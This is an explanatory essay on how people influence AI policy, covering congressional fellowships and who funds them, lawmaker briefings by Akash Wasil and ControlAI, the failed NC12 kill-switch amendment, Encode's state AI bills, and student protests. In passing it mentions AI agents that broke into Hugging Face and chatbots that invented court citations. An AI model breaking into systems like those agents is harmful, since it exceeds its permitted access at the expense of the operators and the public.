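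TechCongress has placed 140 people, and its founder told Roll Call that two-thirds of graduates move into public service and nonprofits. According to TechCongress' guide, which gives an older total of 95 fellows, roughly a third stay in government, a third go to think tanks and campaign groups, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy.

These figures can't show what the fellowships changed, because the programmes choose people who were already heading for policy work. TechCongress selects partly for leadership potential in technology policy and for how applicants plan to use the fellowship in their careers. If 90 of 100 fellows end up in policy and 75 would have got there anyway, the fellowship made the difference for 15 people. If only 30 would have got there anyway, it made the difference for 60, though the reported rate would still be 90 percent.

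A programme could better estimate its effect by comparing what happens to the last few applicants it accepted and the first few it rejected, who should be much alike. It could also choose among equally good finalists by lottery, then compare those who got places with those who didn't. A student would learn far more from either comparison than from the share of alumni who stayed in the field.

Even a perfect study of fellows' careers would not show whether they changed any policy. TechCongress calls it "honestly rare" for a fellow to get a law passed during the placement, and says it judges success more by what fellows learn. That standard is sensible for a training programme but less helpful to someone who took the job because they thought AI needed rules soon.

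### From a fellow's idea to a bill

Kiri Wagstaff's work as a fellow contributed to a bill. She was one of the six AI specialists whom AAAS sent to the Senate in 2023. The association interviewed her on 15 August and offered her the place three days later, and she flew to Washington before the end of the month. She became AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat.

Part of her job was to think of AI legislation. She listed ideas, Kelly told her which ones he preferred, and she developed those with a team. One idea concerned consumers who don't know what AI tools can and can't do. Her favourite example is lawyers who file court papers citing cases that a chatbot made up. On 30 July 2024, Kelly and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the Consumers LEARN AI Act. The bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to develop a national strategy on AI literacy and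 run a public campaign. A companion bill followed in the House that September. Neither passed, and in May 2025 the sponsors tried again, combining the proposal with another bill on AI education.

The evidence linking the fellow to the bill is fairly strong. Wagstaff describes the steps herself, the dates fit her time in Kelly's office, and her job there was to write such proposals. But her account is the only one, and it doesn't show which parts were her work and which came from Kelly's permanent staff. Rounds's office had an AI fellow from the same AAAS group, which may have made it easier to find a Republican sponsor, though that is a guess.

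The case is less encouraging for a beginner. Wagstaff had a doctorate and had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for about two decades. Her bill also requires little of AI companies, because it assigns the duties to the Commerce Department. Although six specialists and many Horizon fellows had arrived, she sums up that Congress's record as "No AI regulation action".

A stricter proposal is much less clearly linked to a fellow. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but it isn't on Wagstaff's list of the AI provisions that became law in that year's defence act. Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office, but his staff didn't reply when a reporter asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill,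 according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It is therefore unclear what part, if any, the fellow played.

### Who pays for the fellows

The same uncertainty makes people suspicious of the fellowships, because outsiders can see who pays a fellow more easily than what the fellow does. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. A fourth fellow, in Blumenthal's office, had come directly from OpenAI.

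Some critics objected to financial ties with AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Blumenthal was proposing at the time that companies should need a licence to build advanced AI. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, argued that this would entrench the few companies able to meet such a requirement. Tim Stretton of POGO objected separately that congressional fellows shouldn't work on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest.

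The other complaint was about attention, and it would apply even if nobody had invested any money. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that people who worry mainly about human extinction would steer Congress away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress might look seriously at AI only once before losing interest.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon rejected both charges. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into his philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that rules for frontier models would burden big companies most and spare smaller rivals. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk, and left the choice of office to others. Two of the Senate offices replied that the senator makes the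 decisions.

Some of these replies are stronger than others. It is hard to see the fellows as agents of a single industry plan, because the companies disagreed about licensing, which Altman had urged on Congress and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed. The claim about screening is weaker, at least for the first cohort. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, and Horizon's description of the programme later dropped the sentence about shared interests.

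Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) extended the charge to AI companies, reporting that Google, Microsoft and others were helping to pay for AAAS's group of AI specialists. AAAS said that five companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, covered about 35 percent of the cost, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. So the companies helped to pay for the fellowship behind the Consumers LEARN AI Act. Nothing suggests that they influenced the Act, but a reader who dislikes Horizon's funding has at least as much reason to dislike AAAS's.

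The fellowships continued after both reports. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by 2025, and Rutgers's notice for the 2027 cohort mentions placements at the White House and the Department of War. The newspaper pointed out that two fellows had worked on chip export controls, which many of Horizon's backers favour. National security hawks favour them too, so that work is weak evidence of donor influence. According to the same article, some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation.

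Horizon's funding has grown harder to follow. The tax filings listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* add up to about $30 million for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of that. More than half came through donor-advised funds, which don't have to disclose whose money they pass on. fundsforNGOs reports that Horizon says it takes nothing from governments or companies, but the individuals behind the gifts could still have large stakes in AI. In 2023, David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the House's ethics office, asked for full disclosure of where such fellows come from, and these filings suggest that his request is still fair.

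TechCongress makes its fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, but the form covers the fellow's own finances and ties, and Stretton objected to the funder's. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar charge in September 2026 against organisations that warn the public about AI.

Zwetsloot and his critics agree that Congress has too few experts of its own. He told Politico that offices need permanent technical staff partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Until Congress pays for these staff itself, a fellow can at least find out who funds the fellowship and tell the office before starting work.

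## The case for going to lawmakers directly

The fellowships have few places, and most go to people who already have some experience. Some campaigners think newcomers needn't wait for a fellowship before approaching lawmakers. Lawmakers deal with dozens of subjects and have little help, so many will give half an hour to anyone who can explain AI plainly and answer basic questions. In these campaigners' view, a newcomer needs a clear account of the problem, a specific request and the patience to send a lot of emails.

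The best-documented attempts are one person's two months in Washington and a small organisation's campaign in the British parliaments.

### Akash Wasil in Washington

In the spring of 2023, Akash Wasil was working at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. He had written for a political magazine at university but had done little practical policy work. While helping the centre answer a government consultation on AI accountability, he began to wonder what policymakers would think of his ideas, such as a licensing system for frontier models. He asked people who worked on AI governance and found that the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* tells this story through an interview of Wasil by hath, another user of the LessWrong forum.

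Wasil sent a short email to staffers who covered technology. It named his employer, described it in a line or two and mentioned the consultation. In May and June he held 50 to 70 meetings with staffers, some in their offices and some by video.

How much such a meeting is worth depends partly on who attends. Offices differ, but Wasil ranks their staff roughly as follows, from most to least influential:

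- The chief of staff runs the office.
- The legislative director oversees its work on policy.
- Legislative assistants each handle several subjects.
- Legislative correspondents mostly answer letters from constituents, the people who live in the member's district.
- Interns and fellows usually come last, although a member who trusts one as the office's expert may give them a lot of influence.

Wasil mostly met assistants and correspondents, along with a few directors. He asked whether they had questions or wanted to hear about his work, and they usually wanted him to start. He introduced the centre, said he focused on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined his ideas for the consultation, then took questions. Some staffers asked about extinction, others asked about deepfakes or how to regulate AI without losing to China, and some asked what a large language model was. Afterwards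 he sent everyone the finished consultation response, with a personal note to those who had shown the most interest.

Many of the people he met took the danger seriously, though he had expected them to dismiss it as science fiction. They had no plans to work on it themselves and were glad that somebody else was. In about 10 percent of offices, staffers told him that their member was thinking of introducing legislation or taking a leading role in someone else's bill. He counted about four staffers (three Democrats and one Republican), or one for every 13 to 18 meetings, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. He thinks finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

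Wasil warns that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not have told him if he was wasting their time. A commenter who had tried policy work in Washington in 2018 argued that the least powerful lawmakers are the easiest to meet and that their staff are skilled at making visitors feel heard.

The same commenter complained that Wasil hadn't mentioned committees. Wasil agreed that they matter, explaining that a new bill goes to a committee whose chair comes from the majority party and largely decides which bills it discusses. Many bills die there because nobody made them a priority, so a bill needs at least one committee member willing to champion it. Congress has no committee for AI, and a bill on the subject may go to several, any of which can stop it. Anyone repeating Wasil's trip could identify the likely committees and write to their members' offices first.

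If he did it again, he would bring draft legislation, because lots of staffers asked whether he had any. He would also carry business cards and a one-page summary from the first day, and write a consultation response much shorter than the one he sent, which was over 20 pages. Before leaving, he would circulate a note explaining his reasons and the risks he saw. He had consulted 10 to 20 people, but rumours still spread that he had acted on his own.

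Wasil had two advantages that a student may lack. First, his email carried the name of an established organisation. While he was in Washington, the Center for AI Safety also published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading scientists and the heads of the main AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He had helped to draft it and cited it in his later meetings, and he thinks it did over 100 times as much good as many of his other projects. Second, GPT-4 had come out that March and staffers were desperate to catch up. He doubts he could have got so many meetings on any other subject. Congressional offices now hear from many more people about AI, so the same email would probably get fewer replies.

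### ControlAI in the British parliaments

ControlAI used the same approach for longer and with more people, although only about three of its staff worked on the UK's parliaments. British politicians have even fewer staff than members of Congress. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that an MP has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. A visitor is therefore more likely to meet the politician in person. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians themselves.

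The campaign moves each politician through five steps, which lgonza and the co-author list:

1. **Cold outreach.** García Martínez first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to everyone worked better than she expected. She followed up relentlessly, and some people thanked her for it.
2. **Briefing.** Two staff usually attend, for about 45 minutes. They explain how developers train AI systems and why nobody fully understands the result. One parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and García Martínez now brings up practical next steps earlier.
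3. **Sign-up.** They ask the politician to put their name to ControlAI's statement.
4. **Public statement.** Some supporters go on to write or speak about the danger in their own words. About 20 had done so by May 2026.
5. **Parliamentary action.** Supporters ask ministers questions, secure debates and propose changes to the law.

Of the 125 politicians who had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, up from one in three a year earlier.

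That rate is high, but it covers only politicians who agreed to meet, and they were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the email. ControlAI hasn't said how many politicians it emailed per meeting, which is the figure a newcomer would most need. Emails from the public were much less effective. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures.

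García Martínez describes the first ten supporters as the hardest to get. Numbers then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and each new signature took less work. New signatures slowed after January 2026, although she wrote early that year that the message was spreading "faster and faster". Andrea (2026), a summary of results by ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti, gives more than 110 UK supporters by the end of January, or about eight a month over 14 months. At most 15 more signed in the next three months, or five a month. The team may have moved on to the later steps, since the two Lords debates, one of them about an international moratorium on superintelligence, took place that January.

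### What happened to amendment NC12

The campaign came closest to changing the law with new clause 12 (NC12). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input and proposed it in March 2026 as an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

NC12 would have let ministers take powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise important computer systems and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install the equipment to do this and hold regular drills. The minister would have had to report to Parliament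 within seven days of ordering a shutdown, and operators could have challenged enforcement in the High Court. Another part would have required reports every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including "superintelligent AI".

The House of Commons took up the bill on 16 June and debated NC12 together with many other amendments. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments on which MPs voted, all of which failed. NC12 was not among them, so it was dropped without a vote when the bill passed the Commons.

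NC12 would almost certainly have lost. The government's side cast between 246 and 258 votes against the other three amendments, and the most popular of them got 162 votes in favor. Only about 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement, and signing it didn't commit them to supporting NC12.

The Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones later proposed a similar emergency power in the House of Lords. He called it a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the proposal. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, says the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere. That is a reasonable objection to a purely national switch, but it has less force against the part of NC12 about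 attacks on British systems by AI running in British data centres.

On 19 October the government proposed a new clause of its own for the same bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), probably writing about the same clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right about its reach, the clause contains much of what ControlAI asks for in its statement.

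ControlAI can't claim much credit on this evidence. Its supporters had kept the subject in front of ministers for most of a year, which may have helped, but by October ministers had other reasons to act, including the Hugging Face break-in in July. Even NC12 was partly a response to events. Computer Weekly connected it with worries about models that can find unknown security flaws, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

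Sobel also planned an AI Security Bill, backed by ControlAI, that would have effectively halted superintelligence development in Britain. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law unless the government supports them.

### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author set ControlAI's record against eight other British campaigns. They conclude that it is among the fastest and the most efficient in its use of staff. Some of ControlAI's staff founded the community to which both writers belong, and much of their data came from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft, so the arithmetic is worth checking.

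Their main figure is about 94 parliamentarians a year. This includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures as well as MPs, while some of the other campaigns counted only MPs. The table below uses the two writers' figures but counts only MPs. It leaves out one campaign that sought pledges from voters, another that sought them from local councillors, and Results UK, for which the writers give no separate number of MPs.

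| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Time | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (climate law) | Signed a parliamentary motion | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | Backed a referendum | 87 | 1 year | 87 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | Backed the bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| ControlAI | Signed the statement | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | about 50 | 3 years | 17 |
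| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 |

Counted this way, ControlAI recruited MPs at the same pace as Zero Hour and at well under half the pace of the People's Pledge. Its lead in efficiency is doubtful too. The comparison puts ControlAI at 31 parliamentarians a year per staff member doing this work. Zero Hour won over about 45 MPs and peers a year with one or two such staff, or 22 to 45 each. The comparison also counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates her first briefings to that September. Counting from then would lower ControlAI's rate by about a fifth.

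The comparison also favours the other campaigns because it uses well-known ones that had done fairly well. An average campaign would probably look worse beside ControlAI. The others also worked on subjects that Parliament already took seriously. Zero Hour began after MPs had declared a climate emergency, and Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch. ControlAI matched Zero Hour, which is impressive given that it had no famous backers and a subject that most politicians hadn't thought about.

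Winning signatures is still far from passing a law, as the writers acknowledge. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the referendum on leaving the EU, but both campaigns had strong public support. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, and 61 percent of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began. Briefings may win the first hundred supporters with little effort, while changing the law may require mass public support. Nine hand-picked campaigns can't settle that question, and unlike the field experiments discussed later, none of them chose at random which politicians to meet.

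### Whether to say "extinction"

When ControlAI showed its draft statement to several staffers and MPs, they all told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She admits she sometimes believed them. ControlAI kept the word, and politicians signed the statement.

The advice was plainly wrong, though the statement's wording made it easier to sign. The sentence about extinction reports what Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have said, so a politician can sign without making the claim personally. At the end, the signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, which the statement doesn't mention. The signatures show that politicians will put their names to a statement that mentions extinction, but they are weaker evidence that the same people would vote for a ban.

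García Martínez makes the case in person the same way. She hands the politician the Center for AI Safety's statement and lets them read who signed it. If she told them herself that AI might wipe out humanity, they would ask how, and she would have to prove it on her own authority. When people object that company bosses exaggerate the danger to attract investment, she answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about it, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

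The opposing worry is that a clumsy newcomer can make things harder for others, since a staffer who has sat through an alarmist or ill-informed meeting may turn down the next request, even from someone better prepared. One fairly prominent person in AI governance explicitly told Wasil not to go to Washington. Wasil considers such fears reasonable but thinks people in the field applied them too broadly and put off useful new efforts. The commenter who had tried in 2018 blamed his failure on being "socially-inept". He advises people to visit Washington before moving and let those already working there judge them.

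Wasil was cautious himself. He mentioned that people could lose control of AI, but as one of several dangers, and he would now emphasize it more. He also concedes that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were completely candid. An adviser who needs to stay on good terms with many offices has more to lose from bluntness than a campaigner who wants a public commitment from each one.

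The evidence on this dispute is one-sided because nobody counts the people campaigns alienate, only those they win over. About half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed didn't sign, and its figures don't show whether they would take a second meeting. Supporters did introduce their colleagues, which they would be unlikely to have done if the briefings had embarrassed them. The method has also worked outside Britain, at least for getting meetings. One ControlAI staff member met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and the Canadian Parliament later held hearings on superintelligence.

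An honest warning seems less likely to make politicians refuse to listen than people fear. The worry about briefing them badly is harder to dismiss, because both Wasil and García Martínez prepared carefully. Wasil read books about Congress, rehearsed with policymakers he knew, asked them for blunt criticism and practised in meetings where less was at stake. García Martínez says she learned more from repetition than from studying politics, and compares briefing to tennis. A beginner can at least learn to avoid jargon and to admit when they don't know an answer.

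### Researchers, advocates and the Center for AI Policy

Perhaps more people in the field should talk to lawmakers, since so few do and so many lawmakers will listen. García Martínez cites Jason Green-Lowe's May 2025 estimate that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe argued that this ratio was backwards. He thinks the main problem is AI companies' bad incentives, which only governments can change. Lawmakers won't act on research they never hear about, and García Martínez quotes his example of a US representative who didn't know that people can't simply read how a large language model works.

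Some researchers disagree. One commented on Wasil's dialogue that until recently people in AI governance had very few requests to make of governments. He thought he knew someone who had been gaining influence inside government but left because people in the field had given them nothing to ask for. If he is right, advocates had little to propose until researchers had done their work. Wasil, who thinks the field does too much research, replied that most published proposals were still headings such as "licensing" rather than anything close to a law.

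Both sides have a point. Staffers asked Wasil for draft legislation, which suggests that the gap was in turning ideas into short bills, which are neither research papers nor general warnings. A simple ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't show this kind of work, or whether one more advocate would achieve more than one more researcher, which is what a person choosing between the two needs to know. García Martínez herself doesn't put much weight on the ratio, though she agrees that advocacy urgently needs more people and money.

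Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which tried to fill the gap. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience. Wasil helped draft its first proposals and introduced its founder to several of the staffers he had met. The center proposed a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware they run on, and could shut down development in a clear emergency. It published a full model bill in April 2024. A year later it revised the bill to suit Republicans better by relying more on private auditors and less on officials.

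In a fundraising appeal, Green-Lowe reported that the centre had held 406 meetings with congressional offices by the spring of 2025. He doesn't treat that number as proof of influence, since even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with a junior staffer. He thinks repeated meetings with senior staff and requests from offices for the centre's advice were better signs. He said three offices accepted the centre's changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. He wouldn't name the offices because that would break Washington's conventions, so outsiders can't check the claim.

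In February 2025 the centre also brought student teams from 14 universities to the Capitol to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI to staffers. Bill Foster, a member of the House, spent half an hour touring the exhibits. Green-Lowe thought one student group could seem idealistic and perhaps naive, but 20 groups working together were harder to dismiss. He had expanded the network to 25 colleges and hoped to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn.

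Traditional donors declined to keep funding the Center for AI Policy, and Green-Lowe warned that it would close within 30 days without new gifts. The centre's *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced that it was shutting down for lack of funds after two years. It had also lost much of its volunteer team soon after the first professionals arrived. Neither the donors' refusal nor the number of meetings, 406, proves whether the meetings worked. But the refusal does show that getting into lawmakers' offices can be easier than finding the money to keep someone going back. Green-Lowe had warned that closing would damage the centre's relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing.

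## The case for organising in public

Lawmakers could listen to the Center for AI Policy and then ignore it without consequences. Organisers want ignoring people to have consequences. They think those in power respond less to good advice than to large numbers of people, elections and embarrassment, because legislators fear losing votes and companies fear losing customers and recruits. A student can't match a lobbyist's contacts but can help fill a street or a town meeting.

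Sneha Revanur, who founded the American advocacy group Encode at 15, has tried both advice and pressure. In a late May interview for 80,000 Hours (Qureshi, 2026), she said that industry lobbyists have had up to 15 years to build relationships, and that a sensible, well-prepared case can still get "clobbered by industry". She thinks people underestimate how much politicians respond to events rather than arguments. She also thinks money works best on subjects that few voters follow, such as cryptocurrency. If she is right, getting voters to care about AI would make the companies' money less effective.

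Voters do seem to care about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The true share is probably lower, because people tend to say a subject matters when they're asked about it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against the Republicans. Even that is more influence than Revanur expected in May, when she thought AI wouldn't yet decide many votes.

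The president can veto AI safety bills that have public support. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, but overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. If every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override, they would still need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

Organisers are trying to make their electoral threat to candidates more specific. According to Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, Guardrails Action told candidates in October 2026 that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules. Other campaigns are still building support. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes the launch that month of Team Human, a campaign in which more than 60 online creators,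 including the YouTuber Mark Rober, are asking for an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Encode, from school chapters to state law

Revanur launched Encode, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020, while she was at high school in Silicon Valley. She first worried that courts and other institutions would hand decisions to biased or unreliable software. The group modelled itself on the youth movements on climate and gun control, and when she was 18, The Hindu reported that it had close to 900 active members in 30 countries. Encode says its members taught workshops in classrooms, lobbied on Capitol Hill for a week at a time, and testified to state legislatures and city councils in favour of limits on facial recognition.

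By 2024 the group claimed a thousand members, all under 25. In *AI 2030*, Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) set out what they wanted by the end of the decade, from labels on AI-made content to a global authority that would set safety standards and monitor the movement of advanced computing hardware. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed *AI 2030*. Governments haven't created the global authority, and Revanur admitted to Quach (2024), in *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, that it would take years.

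Encode then largely gave up on the volunteer network. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the network could get many people in one state to ring their member of Congress, but that turning the efforts of unpaid school and college students into political results was very hard and no longer worthwhile. She had also grown wary of speaking for others. *AI 2030* said the group "represents millions of young people across the globe", but she now thinks it is almost impossible for anyone to claim to be the voice of the people on AI. Encode instead brings in groups that already have a settled view, such as mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths. It lists ten staff, seven of them in Washington.

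Encode's best-known work is on state law. In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill alongside the legislator who introduces it, and Revanur says this role got Encode into many of the negotiations. Encode says it sponsored the two California bills below, but says only that it "helped pass" the New York and Illinois laws.

| Bill | Main requirements | What happened |
|---|---|---|
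| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, outside audits, the ability to shut a model down, and lawsuits by the state over catastrophic harm | Passed both chambers; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating it down |
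| Illinois SB 315 | Outside audits of companies' safety practices | Governor JB Pritzker signed it in 2026 |

SB 1047 was the most ambitious of the four, even though its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had softened it by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models. Encode helped win over labour unions and Hollywood actors. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people would use them. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report recommended transparency and whistleblower protection, which became the core of SB 53.

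The second bill was much weaker. It had no shutdown requirement, and the sponsors had to give up the outside audits in negotiations, which Revanur considered central to the bill. She also concedes that many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily. New York's bill also became weaker. The version legislators passed would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul's deal removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

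A sceptic could say that California would have passed something like SB 53 without Encode, since the governor's own experts had recommended it and new models had alarmed legislators. Revanur accepts much of this and says the law wasn't an against-all-odds victory. But she argues that the first bill, SB 1047, got legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier models and pushed Newsom into appointing the experts. That seems right, because he announced the group when he vetoed the bill. However, Encode was one of several sponsors, and SB 1047 might have reached his desk without Encode's support.

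SB 53 covers models that a company uses internally but hasn't released, and she says this is primarily because Encode argued for it when the industry wanted it out. The provision matters because the most capable models are often unreleased, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. If her account is accurate, a small group of young advocates changed a decision that companies cared about. No legislator or opponent has publicly confirmed who saved the provision, so the claim rests on her word.

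Revanur thinks weaker laws can lead to stronger ones. Illinois's law supports her view, since it required the outside audits that California had dropped less than a year before. A bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted in June 2026 would have applied similar rules nationwide. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes its transparency rules as similar to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and its audits as stronger than Illinois's. But for three years the draft would also have stopped states from passing their own laws on the development of AI models, which is how the standard had been rising.

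Encode's other main job has been blocking such clauses. It says it built the coalition that defeated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The coalition includes family-first conservatives, children's safety groups, and singers who don't want AI to copy their voices. Revanur admits that uniting them against a common enemy is much easier than getting them to agree on a proposal. The coalition's victories therefore don't show that it could pass a federal law.

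The states have kept their powers for now. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that by the end of November, none of the main federal attempts to override them in the previous year had become law. Trahan now wants a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws standing. Encode and Design It For Us, a youth-led coalition for safer technology, had asked for much the same in a September letter to the Senate's leaders, which many other organisations also signed. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also demanded binding government safety standards and compulsory, independent audits.

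*Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) describes the demands a youth-led AI safety group made on 21 October. The group's four goals were to prevent catastrophic risk, let states pass their own laws, protect people against digital fakes, and make companies design products that help and protect their users. The goals on fakes and product design are easier to explain to a voter than catastrophic risk, and parents' groups already campaign on them.

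### OpenAI's subpoena

Encode's success in Sacramento made it a target. In early 2025 it had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, criticising the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. That summer, with SB 53 close to passing, a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home, while Calvin was having dinner with his wife. OpenAI also served a subpoena at Encode's corporate address, which Revanur says is normally the only place it would go. OpenAI called this routine litigation.

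Revanur says the staff worried about the privacy of their text messages and about leaks of their conversations with legislators, and had to take unplanned security measures. The subpoena didn't stop the bill, and it backfired in public. Calvin's description of it on Twitter drew six million views, a senior OpenAI executive felt obliged to reply, and many of the company's employees sided with Encode.

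Encode chose not to press its advantage. Revanur criticised OpenAI's conduct but wrote that it was reasonable for the company to worry about collusion, and that OpenAI "wants to be a force for good". Her interviewer thought she sounded intimidated, but she replied that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill and needed to stay on speaking terms with them.

OpenAI later backed the Illinois bill, including the kind of outside audits it had opposed in California. Revanur attributes this only partly to her restraint. She points first to OpenAI employees who had only recently noticed their company's political activities and begun to complain. She also thinks the company realised it was a mistake to fight moderates such as Alex Bores when angrier politicians were on the way. It is hard to tell from the outside how much each cause mattered, but two of them depend on people being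 more confrontational with OpenAI than Encode was.

### Sit-ins, mock trials and hunger strikes

More than 30 students took a much less polite approach on 10 August 2026, when they occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office. They had attended a training session run by the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, with QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America. Their banner read "Stop Stealing Our Future", and their signs accused OpenAI of buying their senators. The police moved in after two hours, and Sunrise counted 13 arrests.

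The students directed their main demand at politicians. Common Dreams reports that the sit-in was part of a campaign in more than 20 states calling on elected officials to "Dump Big Tech". The protesters complained about jobs, drinking water, data centres, election spending and authoritarianism, but said little about the control of frontier models. There is no evidence that the sit-in changed any decision. The cancellation of Brockman's donation was the kind of retreat the students wanted, but it followed objections from OpenAI's own employees.

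PauseAI usually uses milder tactics to make a more radical demand, an international halt to the development of the most powerful models until people know how to make them safe. In June 2025, several dozen of its supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused Google of breaking a public promise on safety by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI's UK branch making the same complaint. Google said it was keeping its promises.

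The protesters did well to win the support of so many parliamentarians, though they did it by asking for much less than a halt. Some of their members also want a compromise. Nickolas Spiliotopoulos, who led a PauseAI US chapter at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told The New Republic's *OK, Zoomer* that he wants regulation but also "to find a middle ground".

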